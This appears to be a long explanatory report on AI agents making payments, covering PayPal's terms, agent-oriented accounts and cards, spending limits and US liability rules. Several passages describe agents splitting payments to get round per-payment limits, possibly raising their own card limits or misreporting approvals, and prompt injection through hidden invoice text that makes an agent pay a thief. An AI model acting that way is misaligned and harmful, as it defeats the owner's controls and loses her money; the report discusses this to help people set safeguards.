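PayPal currently supports agents that collect money for a business much more fully than agents that spend money for a consumer. A consumer's agent can choose the goods, but in the checkout that PayPal describes in most detail, the consumer still approves the payment.

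### What the user agreement allows

PayPal's US user agreement of June 29, 2026 has no clause on AI agents, so its general clauses on passwords, robots and other people's use of an account determine what an agent may do. The September 1 revision changed only the rules on business payments. PayPal updated the agreement again on November 4, so the June clauses are worth checking against that version.

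The agreement makes customers responsible for keeping "adequate security and control" of their passwords and codes. It doesn't expressly forbid them to give these to someone else, but two other clauses make customers who do so responsible for the consequences.

The first concerns unauthorised transactions, which PayPal defines as payments "that you did not authorize and that did not benefit you". PayPal normally covers these in full if the customer reports them in time and cooperates. But a payment doesn't qualify if the customer gave someone her login and that person exceeded the authority she gave them, unless she had already told PayPal that the person no longer had her permission. A similar clause on errors has no exception for customers who gave such notice.

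The second clause requires the customer to cover claims against PayPal that arise from the acts of anyone she allows to use her account. If her agent's developer used the account to cheat a seller, and the seller sued PayPal, PayPal could ask her to pay its legal fees.

These clauses refer to "someone" and "that individual", which fit a human assistant better than software. A customer might argue that an AI agent is neither. PayPal could answer that the agent is her tool, like a browser, and that she made the payment herself. Under either reading, she would be liable for the payment under the contract, though federal law may limit her loss. Wells Fargo has avoided the question by naming AI agents in its terms, as PYMNTS reported in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

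Without written permission, a PayPal customer must not use "any robot, spider, other automatic device, or manual process to monitor or copy" its websites. An agent that checks a balance page every hour is plainly monitoring. An agent that logs in once to pay a bill is harder to classify, because the rule doesn't mention making payments, but the agent may have to copy the page's contents to find the right button. The toolkit avoids this problem because PayPal grants the toolkit's users a licence to connect in the way the documentation describes.

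PayPal also forbids customers to use an anonymising proxy or to connect from a country outside its permitted list. An owner in Ohio might break either rule without knowing it if her agent's developer runs the browser on a distant server.

The Acceptable Use Policy mainly covers what people buy and sell. According to ConductAtlas' *PayPal Acceptable Use Policy*, which tracks the text as of September 11, cryptocurrencies, virtual game currencies and similar digital assets need PayPal's approval first. PayPal allows gambling and paid prize contests only if the operator and its customers are all in places where the activity is legal. A shopping agent would need to check purchases against these rules, because a seemingly harmless purchase could put the account at risk.

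PayPal must give consumers 21 days' notice of changes that reduce their rights, but businesses get only five days, so a developer who builds a product on a business account may have less than a week to adapt it. PayPal can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, after giving notice.

### Limits, holds and linked accounts

A limitation restricts account actions such as sending or withdrawing money. PayPal may impose one if it suspects someone is using the account without the owner's knowledge, or if the activity seems unusual. Legitimate use of an AI agent could trigger a limitation for either reason. The customer normally has to supply information before PayPal removes the limitation, and refusing to confirm her identity is itself a breach of the agreement.

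A hold makes particular funds unavailable. PayPal generally keeps a risk-based hold for up to 21 days after a payment arrives, though a dispute can extend it to 180 days. If the customer has broken the Acceptable Use Policy, or PayPal reasonably needs protection against liability, it can hold the whole balance for up to 180 days. The September 15 version still included this clause. A court order or regulatory requirement can keep the money frozen longer.

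PayPal can also place a reserve on a business account. In its example, it holds 10% of each day's receipts for 90 days. If the bakery's agent collected $200 a day, PayPal would hold $20 of it, and the total held would reach $1,800 before PayPal released any. An agent that counted that money as available could order flour the bakery couldn't pay for.

Under these terms, the usual precaution of giving an AI agent a separate account with little money in it offers less protection. Suppose the bakery opens a second PayPal account, puts in $500 and links its bank account. The agent sells a wedding cake for $900 but fails to arrange delivery, and the buyer wins a refund after the bakery has withdrawn the $900. PayPal can take the $500 balance and charge the remaining $400 to the linked bank account. It can also recover a negative balance from the bakery's other PayPal accounts. If the second account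 had no linked bank account or card, PayPal could take less money directly, but the bakery would still owe the debt.

PayPal may give a business account routing and account numbers, issued by The Bancorp Bank. If someone uses those numbers to take money without authorization, the business has until 8 p.m. Pacific time on the next business day to report it. After that, the business must try to recover the money from whoever took it. An owner who lets her agent work unattended from Friday to Wednesday could miss the deadline.

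### Three users under these terms

The bakery's invoicing agent fits the agreement best because the bakery owns the account, PayPal has licensed the connection, and each café decides whether to pay. If the developer switches on only the functions for creating invoices, sending them and sending payment reminders, the agent can't issue a refund or accept a claim.

The bakery's agent can still cost the owner money by making mistakes. Suppose it bills three cafés twice for the same order, and each pays the second invoice and then complains that no bread came for it. If the bakery had 150 sales over the previous three months, those three claims would put its dispute rate at 2%. PayPal charges higher dispute fees once the rate reaches 1.5% and the business has had more than 100 sales in that period. The owner would pay them, because PayPal deals with her business and not with the agent.

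A consumer who gives a shopping agent her password is in a weaker position. If the agent monitors the site, she may be breaking the rule on robots. Suppose she asks for $40 of baking tins and the agent buys a $400 mixer. PayPal could refuse her claim because she gave the agent her login and it exceeded its authority. She would also find it hard to show that the purchase "did not benefit" her if she had the mixer. She would do better to ask the seller for a return.

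The result would be different if a thief stole the password from her laptop and bought the mixer. PayPal's protection for unauthorised transactions should then apply, because she gave the thief no authority. The case is less clear if the thief stole the password from the agent's developer. She shared the login with the developer, but the clause about exceeding authority doesn't obviously cover a stranger who stole it.

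She could avoid much of this by letting the agent fill the cart but approving the payment herself. She would then see the $400 total before any money moved.

The third user is an AI agent whose account is in someone else's name. If its operator used a stranger's details, the application would contain false information, which the agreement forbids. PayPal could close the account and hold the balance. Because the account is in the stranger's name, PayPal might contact them first about unpaid debts.

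If a friend willingly opens the account, her details are true, so PayPal may find nothing wrong at first. But she is the customer, even if the agent earned all the money in the account. She can withdraw the money, and she is liable for refunds, disputes and taxes on the agent's sales. In its fraud warning, PayPal tells users to "Only send money for yourself and not for others", which the arrangement seems to contradict. If PayPal had already restricted the operator's own account, using the friend's account to get round the restriction would be a clear breach.

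The arrangement also lasts only as long as the friend takes part. PayPal may ask her for documents at any time, and she can't transfer the account to anyone without PayPal's consent. If nobody logs in for two years, PayPal may close the account and send the money to her address or, where the law requires, to the state as unclaimed property. Using only an access token might not count as logging in, even if an agent did so regularly.

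### Venmo, Stripe and Wise

Comparable services differ mostly in whom they serve and where they enforce limits. Venmo, which PayPal owns, is mainly for payments between people in the United States, and it expects sellers to use a business profile or mark payments as purchases. Stripe mainly serves businesses and has its own agent toolkit. Developers can create a restricted key that works only for chosen functions, so a thief who copied a key for invoices couldn't use it to issue refunds. Stripe's servers enforce this limit, which makes it a stronger safeguard than a switch inside the business's own software. Wise lets a business's software start international transfers, which is closer to what the bakery needs to pay a foreign supplier. In the UK and the EU, however, rules on proving the payer's identity limit what a business's own token can do, and the owner generally has to approve the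 payment herself.

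## Accounts and cards opened for an AI agent's use

A business can open a second account or a card for an AI agent to spend from, instead of giving the agent access to its main account. The business passes the identity checks and owns the money, and the agent can pay only within set limits. Several companies launched such products in 2026.

A separate account has its own number and balance. Sub-accounts divide one customer's money into labelled parts, which helps with bookkeeping, but the bank may have the right to cover a shortfall in one part from another. A virtual card usually draws on an account or a credit line rather than holding money itself, so only the card's limits stop the agent from spending the rest of the customer's funds.

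### Opening an account with Meow

Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, began letting AI agents apply for business accounts in April 2026. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) announced that an agent could apply, complete the identity checks, and then issue cards and pay contractors. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* described a service with "no human required to initiate any action".

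Humans have a larger role in Meow's own guides. *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026), by Meow's chief executive, goes through the application step by step. The table combines his guide with the instructions Meow gave to AI agents in November.

| Step | What the AI agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Email check | Submits a six-digit code | Copies the code from her inbox, unless the agent can read her email |
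| Business details | Takes them from the company's documents and fills in the form | Supplies missing facts and checks the result |
| Owners | Records each owner of 25% or more and each authorised signer | Supplies their details |
| Legal agreements | Passes on a link | Reads and accepts them |
| Identity check | Passes on a link | Proves her identity, for example with a photograph of her driving licence and a selfie |
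| Review, typically up to 48 hours | Checks progress and passes on questions | Answers anything the agent can't |
| First login | Starts the login | Sets a password and a second proof of identity, then chooses the agent's permissions |

A customer who has an AI agent open an account must still pass an identity check, accept the contracts and set up the login. These steps may take only minutes, but the application can't succeed without them. In June, Arvanaghi (2026) wrote in *The One-Prompt Business* that an agent can open an account "almost entirely" without human involvement. He counted the identity check as the only required human step, which leaves out the contracts and the login. When someone at a venture capital fund tried the service for Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), the agent worked alone until a human had to sign off on the verification documents.

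Meow has since added company formation. In June, Arvanaghi wrote that fully automated formation did not yet exist and that a new company typically waited one to two weeks for its tax number. Under the November instructions, an agent can draft and submit the formation order, but a human pays for it and the company's responsible party must pass an identity check.

Meow accepts only legal entities as customers. Its terms of service, updated on September 28, exclude consumers and sole proprietors, so the bakery's owner would have to incorporate her business before applying (Meow, 2026). Like a bank, Meow also requires a company to provide information to verify its larger owners and a person in control.

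Meow isn't a bank, and the accounts in Arvanaghi's guide are provided by Grasshopper Bank. Meow's terms also cover accounts at Cross River Bank. Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement* is a contract between the bank and the company depositing the money, with Meow as a service provider. The bank therefore owes the balance to that company, and neither Meow nor the agent owns it. This direct contract matters if an intermediary such as Meow fails. When Synapse, a firm that connected financial apps to banks, collapsed in 2024, many of the apps' users lost access to their money for months because the records didn't match.

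### Which Meow payments need approval

Under the November instructions, every transfer or bill that an agent creates stays a draft until a person approves it in Meow. This applies to ACH transfers, wires, cryptocurrency payments and transfers between the company's own accounts. An agent could prepare the bakery's $120 payment to its flour supplier, but the owner would have to approve it.

An agent can create a single-use virtual card with a limit of $1,000, unless Meow has set a different limit for the business. The instructions tell the agent to confirm with the user first, but they don't describe the card as a draft awaiting approval. An AI model can fail to follow an instruction, so this is a weaker safeguard than an approval step enforced by Meow's system. The limit applies to each card separately, so an agent could spend $10,000 with ten cards unless the business also has a daily cap.

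Meow's descriptions of its approval rules have varied. In April, Crawford promised, "No approval means no movement." In June, Arvanaghi wrote in one passage that every movement of funds needed approval, and in another that only payments above the customer's threshold did. Meow's *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself*, from August, listed an optional "full autonomy" setting. The November instructions are stricter about transfers, but a business would still be wise to test its settings with a small payment.

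Crawford wrote that customers could approve payments in Claude, by text message or on Telegram. Approving a payment in Meow itself, after a separate login, is safer than approving it through the agent's chat, because a faulty or hijacked agent might misreport what the owner agreed to.

Arvanaghi argues that prompt injection can't give an agent permissions it never had, because Meow's system enforces the limits. This is an advantage over a shared password, but an attacker could still misuse the permissions the agent does have, for example by getting it to create a card and buy something useless.

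Meow's terms make the customer fully responsible for all activity in the account and forbid access through any "agent" or other tool that Meow hasn't provided. The more natural reading is that an agent may use Meow's official connection but may not browse the website as a human would, though a literal reading could exclude the customer's own AI agent.

### Ant International and Robinhood

On September 18, Ant International launched Account for Agent, a business account that AI agents can pay from. PYMNTS's *Ant International Unveils 100 Products to Drive Agentic Financial Operations* (2026) reports that Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity as it happens, and that the business can step in.

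Ant also promises to cover all losses if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. Large US banks took nearly the opposite position in their new terms that autumn. The value of Ant's promise depends on how Ant distinguishes an agent's mistake from a customer's. If the bakery's owner tells her agent to "order the usual" and it buys last December's holiday quantity, she would call that a misreading, but Ant could say her instruction was vague.

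Agents using Ant's payment protocol can pay each other as little as $0.000001. A $500 balance would cover 500 million such payments, far too many for a human to approve one by one, so limits on total spending matter much more than limits on each payment.

The first of Robinhood's two products for consumers is a trading account for the agent alone. Customers fund it separately from the rest of their portfolio, according to eWeek's *Robinhood Now Lets AI Agents Trade Stocks, Spend Money*. As long as the agent can't trade with borrowed money, it can lose only what the customer puts in. The account launched with shares only, and Quartz (2026) reported plans to add options, cryptocurrency and futures. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, but disconnecting it wouldn't undo the trades it had already made.

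The other product is a virtual credit card, which the agent uses through Robinhood's MCP server. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent can fetch the card's details and see its settings and spending history, but it can't see the customer's main card number. Only the customer controls the spending limit, and they can choose whether to approve each purchase, according to the release quoted in PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets Customers Use AI Agents for Trades and Card Payments*.

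Robinhood's product page suggests using the card to buy concert tickets and limited-edition trainers, and to book tables at busy restaurants. Waiting a few minutes for approval can mean missing out on these, so the customers who want the card most have a reason to turn approval off. But the card has no prepaid balance, and whatever the agent spends becomes a debt that the customer owes to the card issuer.

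### Other banks and card issuers

Yang reported in November, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, that what an agent can do now depends heavily on the account holder's bank. Smaller banks have reason to be more open to agents, because they can win customers from large banks and have fewer idle deposits to lose.

Their contracts can still leave the risk with the customer. Grasshopper Bank runs a trial programme that connects AI models to customers' account data. Under its terms, customers accept that a model may misread their finances or give them bad advice, and the bank isn't responsible for the model's inaccuracies.

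Businesses can use Stripe's card-issuing service to create virtual cards through software, restrict them to certain types of merchant and set spending limits. A business's own program can also approve or decline each purchase as it happens. This suits a developer who wants to give each of 100 agents its own card, though the developer has to write and maintain the rules. The Next Web reported that Stripe had previewed a service for payments between agents in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value.

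Meow's *Which business banking platforms keep the business as the verified account holder* lists Mercury and Slash as comparable services. Meow competes with both, so its comparison is weak evidence about which service is better.

It is too early to judge the safety of these products from their record. Most are months old, and the launch announcements give no figures for losses or disputed payments. When Robinhood launched its product, Finovate cautioned that giving agents any direct access to financial accounts carries risk.

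### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | Payments beyond the money in the account | Loss of the whole balance |
| Amount per payment | One large mistake, such as paying $1,200 on a $120 invoice | Many small payments |
| Daily total | A rapid run of payments | A slow loss that nobody notices |
| Permitted payees | Payments to strangers | Overpaying an approved supplier |
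| Expiry | Use of a forgotten card or token | Losses before the expiry date |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large payments that a human can see are wrong | Smaller payments, and large ones that look right |
| Instant cut-off | New payments once someone has noticed a fault | Payments already made |

An agent can get around some of these limits without any bad intent. If the bakery limits each payment to $50, the agent can't pay a $120 flour invoice all at once. It may treat the refusal as an obstacle and pay $40 three times. It could get past a $100 approval threshold in the same way. A provider can prevent this by adding up the payments to each supplier over a day or a week.

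A list of permitted payees helps prevent theft because an attacker who controls the agent can't simply send himself the money. But if the list includes a large online marketplace, the agent can buy almost anything, including gift cards. Meow lets a business restrict a card to named merchants. Only for accounts at Grasshopper Bank, it also offers a separate list of companies that may withdraw money by ACH, with a maximum amount for each. That list doesn't restrict payments the business sends.

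Whether a person approves a payment depends on what the request shows. If the bakery's owner receives a request to pay $120 to "Valley Flour", she will probably approve it, even if the agent took the bank details from a forged invoice. She is also likely to check her fortieth request of the day less carefully than her first.

Someone has to notice a problem before they can cut off the agent, so this control is most useful with immediate notifications. A merchant may still collect on a card purchase that the issuer approved just before the cutoff.

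The provider's system should enforce the limits, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. Robinhood promises this for its card's spending limit. Meow has a command that lets an agent update its own card, so a business should check whether the agent could use it to raise the card's limit.

### The greatest possible loss

Suppose the bakery puts $500 in an account for its agent, with limits of $50 per payment and $200 per day. Then a fault makes the agent pay for worthless goods as fast as the limits allow, and the bakery recovers nothing. The greatest loss is the smallest of these three amounts:

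- $50 × the number of payments the agent can make
- $200 × the number of daily allowances it can use
- $500 + any money added to the account

The agent may reach its daily limit within an hour by making four payments of $50, so the loss is $200 whether the owner notices after an hour or just before a full day has passed. After a week the loss is $500, because the agent spends $200 on each of the first two days and the last $100 on the third.

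These figures assume that the provider applies the limit to any 24-hour period. If the limit instead resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11:30 p.m. can spend $200 before midnight and another $200 just after, for a total loss of $400 within an hour.

If the bakery's main account automatically refills the agent's account to $500 every night, the daily limit still limits the loss, but the balance no longer does.

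| Fault noticed after | $500, no refill | Refilled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $200 | $200 |
| One day | $200 | $200 |
| One week | $500 | $1,400 |
| 30 days | $500 | $6,000 |
| One week, if the limit resets at midnight | $500 | $1,600 |

The figure in the last row is higher because a seven-day period can span eight calendar dates. Refilling makes no difference on the first day, so an owner who tests the arrangement for an afternoon won't see the danger.

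The daily limit matters even more if refills happen instantly. Without a daily limit, an agent that made one $50 payment a minute would empty a fixed $500 balance in ten minutes, but with instant refills it would spend $3,000 in the first hour.

The bakery could keep some of the convenience by allowing one automatic $500 refill a week and requiring approval for any others. The most it could lose in a week would then be $1,000, the original balance plus one refill. If the owner reviews the account only on Fridays, she should base the limits on how much it could lose in a week.

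The calculation covers money that leaves the account, but the agent could also commit the bakery to future payments. A 12-month software subscription at $45 a month is within every limit when the agent signs up, yet it costs $540 in total. Cancelling the card would stop the monthly charges, but the seller might still claim the remaining payments under the contract.

### Use and ownership

In all these arrangements, the agent can make payments from the account within any limits that apply, but the customer owns the money and is responsible for what happens to it.

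The agreement for Increase Bank, a bank chartered in Washington state, makes the same distinction between an account's owner and a user the account holder has authorised to control its funds. Similarly, a shop manager may sign the shop's cheques without owning the money in its account.

At Meow's launch, Crawford wrote of making agents "first-class participants in the banking system". By September, Meow's *AI Agents and Business Accounts* (2026) advised that an agent "should never become the legal customer" or serve as a beneficial owner, officer or signer.

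Suppose the bakery labels an account "Flour Agent" and gives the agent full autonomy over the $500 in it. If the bakery fails to pay its rent and the landlord wins a court judgment, he can try to collect from that account, just as he could from any other account the bakery owns. If the owner deletes the agent, the bakery keeps the $500. If the agent earns $300 by selling recipes online, the bakery owns that money too, and must report it for tax and handle any refund requests.

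If the owner forms a separate company to hold the agent's account, which Meow's formation service makes easier, that company owns the money. The bakery's landlord generally can't take it directly, though if the bakery owns shares in the company, he may be able to go after those. If the agent runs up a $2,000 debt in the new company's name and the company has only $500, the supplier generally can't collect the remaining $1,500 from the company's owner. She could still have to pay if she personally guaranteed the debt, or if she mixed the company's money with her own and a court declined to treat the company as separate from her.

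## Authorisation: who bears the loss when an AI agent pays wrongly

US law treats consumers and businesses differently when an AI agent pays the wrong person or the wrong amount. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, caps consumers' losses from payments they did not authorise. But the cap probably doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by an agent that the consumer has given account access. Businesses have no such cap on their bank transfers. Credit cards have separate rules, which give both consumers and businesses more protection.

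### What Regulation E protects

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, including balances at payment services such as PayPal. It applies to debit card payments, ACH transfers and instant payments, but not to most wire transfers.

Under section 1005.2(m) of the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without "actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list three exclusions, including transfers by the bank or its employees (for which the consumer isn't liable anyway) and fraud by the consumer or an accomplice.

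The remaining exclusion matters most for AI agents. If a consumer "furnished" an access device to someone, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that they are no longer authorised. The CFPB defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" that a consumer can use to start transfers, so a banking password qualifies.

Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly she reports it.

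| When the consumer tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | The amounts above, plus every later unauthorised transfer that the bank proves a timely report would have prevented |

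The $500 cap applies only to the extent that the delay caused the loss. In a CFPB example, a thief takes $100 within the two days and $600 afterwards, before the consumer reports it. She loses $50 from the early theft and $450 from the later one, for a total of $500. If the thief takes $600 within the two days and $100 afterwards, she loses only $150.

The two days run from when the consumer learns of the theft. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief steals a debit card on Monday and spends $35 on Tuesday. The consumer finds out on Wednesday and tells the bank on Friday, which is within the two days. If her AI agent had noticed the payment on Tuesday but told her only on Wednesday, she would probably still count as having learned of it on Wednesday. The 60 days, however, run from the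 date the bank sends the statement, even if she leaves her statements for the agent to read.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection. The bank must start investigating promptly once she reports a problem, even by phone, and under the statute it must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

### Why an agent's mistake is usually the customer's loss

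The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, warned in its January white paper that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The argument rests on the CFPB's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. If a consumer gives her access device to someone such as a relative or co-worker, with authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority, she is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. For example, a woman who lends her brother her debit card for groceries bears the loss if he buys a television. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, she also bears the loss from its mistakes.

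Unlike the brother, an AI agent isn't a person, which Regulation E defines as a human or an organisation. A customer could therefore argue that she never furnished her password to a "person" and that the exclusion doesn't apply. But the same argument also removes her protection, because an unauthorised transfer must be started by a person other than the consumer. If the agent isn't a person, the payment looks like her own act, carried out with a tool, much as if she had mistyped the amount.

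If a developer runs the agent on its own servers, the bank could also argue that the customer furnished her password to the developer, which is an organisation and therefore a person. She would lose on that argument too. The point that software isn't a person helps her mainly when a human thief caused the payment, because the thief acted without authority and she didn't furnish anything to him.

Authority for one task can cover another, within limits. The official comment describes a helper who is allowed to make some transfers but also makes others. Suppose a customer gives an agent her password only so that it can warn her about a low balance, and it pays a bill. The comment doesn't quite fit, because she never authorised any transfer. The bank would still have a good case, because the exclusion in the regulation itself requires only that she furnished the access device.

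She would be better off if she had given the agent a read-only token. Such a token can't start a transfer, so it isn't an access device, and giving it to the agent doesn't trigger the exclusion. A token with a payment limit would also help. If the bank had agreed to a $500 limit and sent $3,000 anyway, she could claim that the bank made an "incorrect" transfer, which is an error it must correct.

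The hardest case is an agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection. The CFPB considers a transfer unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet to take money, even though the phone and wallet are hers. Prompt injection is similar in that the attacker picks the payee and the amount, and the customer's software makes the payment.

The bank could answer that the attacker never gained access to the account and only wrote text that an agent with valid access acted on. On this view, the agent is like a brother who believes a con man's story and sends him money from his sister's account, so the loss is hers.

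The better comparison probably depends on what the attacker wrote. If an invoice contains hidden commands that override the customer's instructions, the attacker is controlling her agent, and the case is closer to the hacked phone. If the agent pays a forged invoice that would also have fooled a careful person, nobody has taken control of it. A consumer who falls for a forged invoice and sends the money herself has no claim for an unauthorised transfer, and it is hard to see why using an agent should improve her position.

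### A $3,000 loss in four cases

Suppose the bakery's owner also uses an AI agent for her household, and $3,000 leaves her personal account in a single payment or appears on her personal credit card.

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that this person may use the card. Under the official commentary, a cardholder is also liable when someone she lets use her card overspends, until she notifies the card issuer. The card networks go further than the law and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

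| What went wrong | Likely loss on a bank transfer | Likely loss on a credit card | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her instruction | $3,000 | $3,000, unless the seller agrees to a refund | Fairly certain |
| Hidden text made the agent pay a thief | $50 or less if the transfer counts as unauthorised, otherwise $3,000 | Probably nothing | Uncertain for the transfer, less so for the card |
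| The agent paid after she cut it off | Nothing if she had told the bank, otherwise $3,000 | Nothing if she had told the issuer, otherwise probably $3,000 | Fairly certain |
| A thief stole her password or card number from the agent's developer | $50 if she reports it within two business days | Nothing | Nearly certain |

**A misread instruction.** An agent's owner asks it to "hold" a holiday cottage for August, and it pays the full $3,000 rent, which is non-refundable. She gave the agent access and some authority, and she benefits from the payment because she can use the cottage. The bank made no error, since it sent the amount it was told to send. If the payment was made by credit card, she could dispute the charge if the cottage didn't exist or differed from the listing, but not because she changed her mind.

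In a **prompt injection** attack, a thief plants hidden text that makes an agent misuse its owner's money. If the agent paid by bank transfer, the result depends on whether a court would treat it like a hacked phone or like a relative who had access to the account and was tricked. The owner has a reasonable argument that she didn't authorise the payment, and the bank has the burden of proof. She is in a better position if the payment was by credit card. A thief who charges the card through a fake shop knows that the agent has no authority, so he can't claim that it appeared to have it. If the agent instead bought $3,000 of gift cards from an honest shop and sent the codes to the thief, the shop could argue that it reasonably believed the order was authorised.

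**A payment after revocation.** Under the official comment, who bears the loss depends on whether the owner notified her bank. She can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment she posts it, even if no employee reads it. Switching the agent off in the bank's own app should be enough because it tells the bank, but switching it off in the agent's settings tells only the developer.

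**A stolen password.** Under the CFPB's guidance, a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster hacks a merchant or lender and takes a consumer's money using account details she willingly shared with that company. The same should apply if the hacked company is an AI developer. If the thief takes the whole $3,000 in one night, her loss is $50 even if she waits a week to report it, because reporting sooner would not have prevented the theft. If the thief has only a credit card number and uses it online, the cardholder owes nothing under the commentary on Regulation Z.

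The bank may be unable to tell these cases apart. Signed mandates, which record what the customer permitted, are meant to provide some of the evidence it needs.

### Whether a bank's contract can move the loss

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement with a consumer from containing a provision "which constitutes a waiver of any right" that the act confers (15 USC 1693l). A contract can therefore lower the act's limits on a consumer's losses, but can't raise them. The CFPB concludes that a contract which tries to restrict consumers' rights beyond what the law provides is a violation. This guidance doesn't bind courts, but the ban on waivers is in the statute.

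The new terms at Wells Fargo and Citi, which treat whatever an AI agent does as the customer's own act, therefore have different effects in the four cases. When an agent misreads an instruction, the terms change little, because the consumer would normally bear the loss anyway. When a thief steals the password from the developer, the terms can't remove the $50 limit. Citi's clause on hacked agents is the most open to challenge if the bank applies it when a hacker has used a consumer's stolen login.

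The wording could matter in cases of prompt injection. A bank might argue that the customer agreed in advance that the agent had actual authority for anything it did, so there was no right for the contract to waive. The CFPB accepts that a consumer may have given a third party actual authority. But if a contract could create authority that the customer never actually gave, a bank could declare every theft authorised, which would defeat the ban on waivers. A court would probably want evidence of what the customer had permitted.

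The same reasoning applies to a clause that makes the customer prove she revoked the agent's access. The regulation requires her only to take reasonable steps to inform the bank, and the statute puts the burden of proof on the bank.

A bank may still forbid AI agents and close the account of a customer who uses one. If she breaks that rule and a thief then steals her login from the agent's developer, the limits on her liability still apply, because even negligence can't raise them. She can also sue over a violation of the act for her actual losses, statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, and her legal costs.

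### What banks, consumer advocates and regulators want

Bank lawyers disagree about whether banks or their customers have more to lose. Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". An opinion article in American Banker, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, argued that banks may not be liable under Regulations E and Z when an agent pays wrongly. Both could be right. The exclusion for furnished access favours banks, but a bank that can't show who made a payment may have to refund it even if the customer's agent was at fault.

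The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes to statutes or regulations unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests private rules instead, like those of the card networks, that would bind developers, merchants and banks. It also warns that agents looking for lower fees may route payments through stablecoins or other new systems that have fewer protections.

In its October 2025 *Comment Letter* to the CFPB about the data-sharing rule, the Consumer Bankers Association also discussed who should be liable when someone compromises a customer's credentials. The association supported consumers' access to their own data but objected to the rule. The letter was about data sharing in general, so it is better evidence of how banks see shared passwords than of what they want for AI agents.

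Consumer advocates draw on experience with payment scams. Sanchez-Adams (2025), in *Fraud in Focus*, written testimony to a House subcommittee for the National Consumer Law Center, argued that teaching people about fraud is necessary but won't solve the problem. This is even truer of prompt injection, because a customer can't learn to spot text that only her agent reads. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, argued for enforcement on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America. He cited the CFPB's January 2025 order that the company behind Cash App pay customers $175 million, partly for failing to investigate unauthorised transactions properly, and contrasted it with the agency's later retreat.

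A customer could instead try to recover her loss from the agent's developer. Participants at the association's 2025 symposium thought product liability or negligence law might allow this, but doubted that many people would sue over small sums. Developers' terms usually require arbitration and rule out class actions, and pursuing a $3,000 claim individually could easily cost more than the customer recovered.

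Federal authorities have not yet settled who bears the loss. In June, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois said he worried about "the legal certainty of what happens when a payment goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

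California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, PYMNTS reported on December 8. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described wider scrutiny of the banks' terms. Neither inquiry has produced a ruling.

Fairness is a different test from the ban on waivers. A clause might be lawful because it applies only "subject to applicable law" and still mislead a customer into thinking she can't claim for a stolen password. If she never reports the theft, the bank benefits from a term it couldn't enforce. California's power over national banks is limited, however, because federal law overrides state rules that significantly interfere with those banks' business.

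Customers can also lose money when an AI agent's recommendations are biased. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators want to know who pays for the recommendations AI assistants make about credit cards and bank accounts. A human agent would normally have to disclose such a payment to the principal. If an AI agent steers a customer to an expensive card because the issuer pays the agent's developer, Regulation E gives her no remedy, since she authorised every payment.

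Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect lawsuits to test how far existing consumer laws extend.

### Business accounts

Regulation E doesn't cover the bakery's own account. When the bakery sends money by wire, ACH or instant payment, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted. Debits that a supplier pulls from the account come under Nacha's rules and the bank's contract.

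Under Article 4A, the bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An AI agent that logs in with a bakery's real credentials passes the procedure, so the bakery bears the loss if the agent pays $3,000 by mistake.

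The bakery can shift the loss back only if it proves that whoever caused the payment was not someone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, and did not gain access through the bakery's systems or use information from a source the bakery controlled. It doesn't matter how careful the bakery was. The bakery would probably fail this test if an attacker used prompt injection through its own inbox. If a thief took the password from the developer's servers, the bakery could argue that it didn't control those servers, and the bank could reply that the bakery had entrusted the developer with the password.

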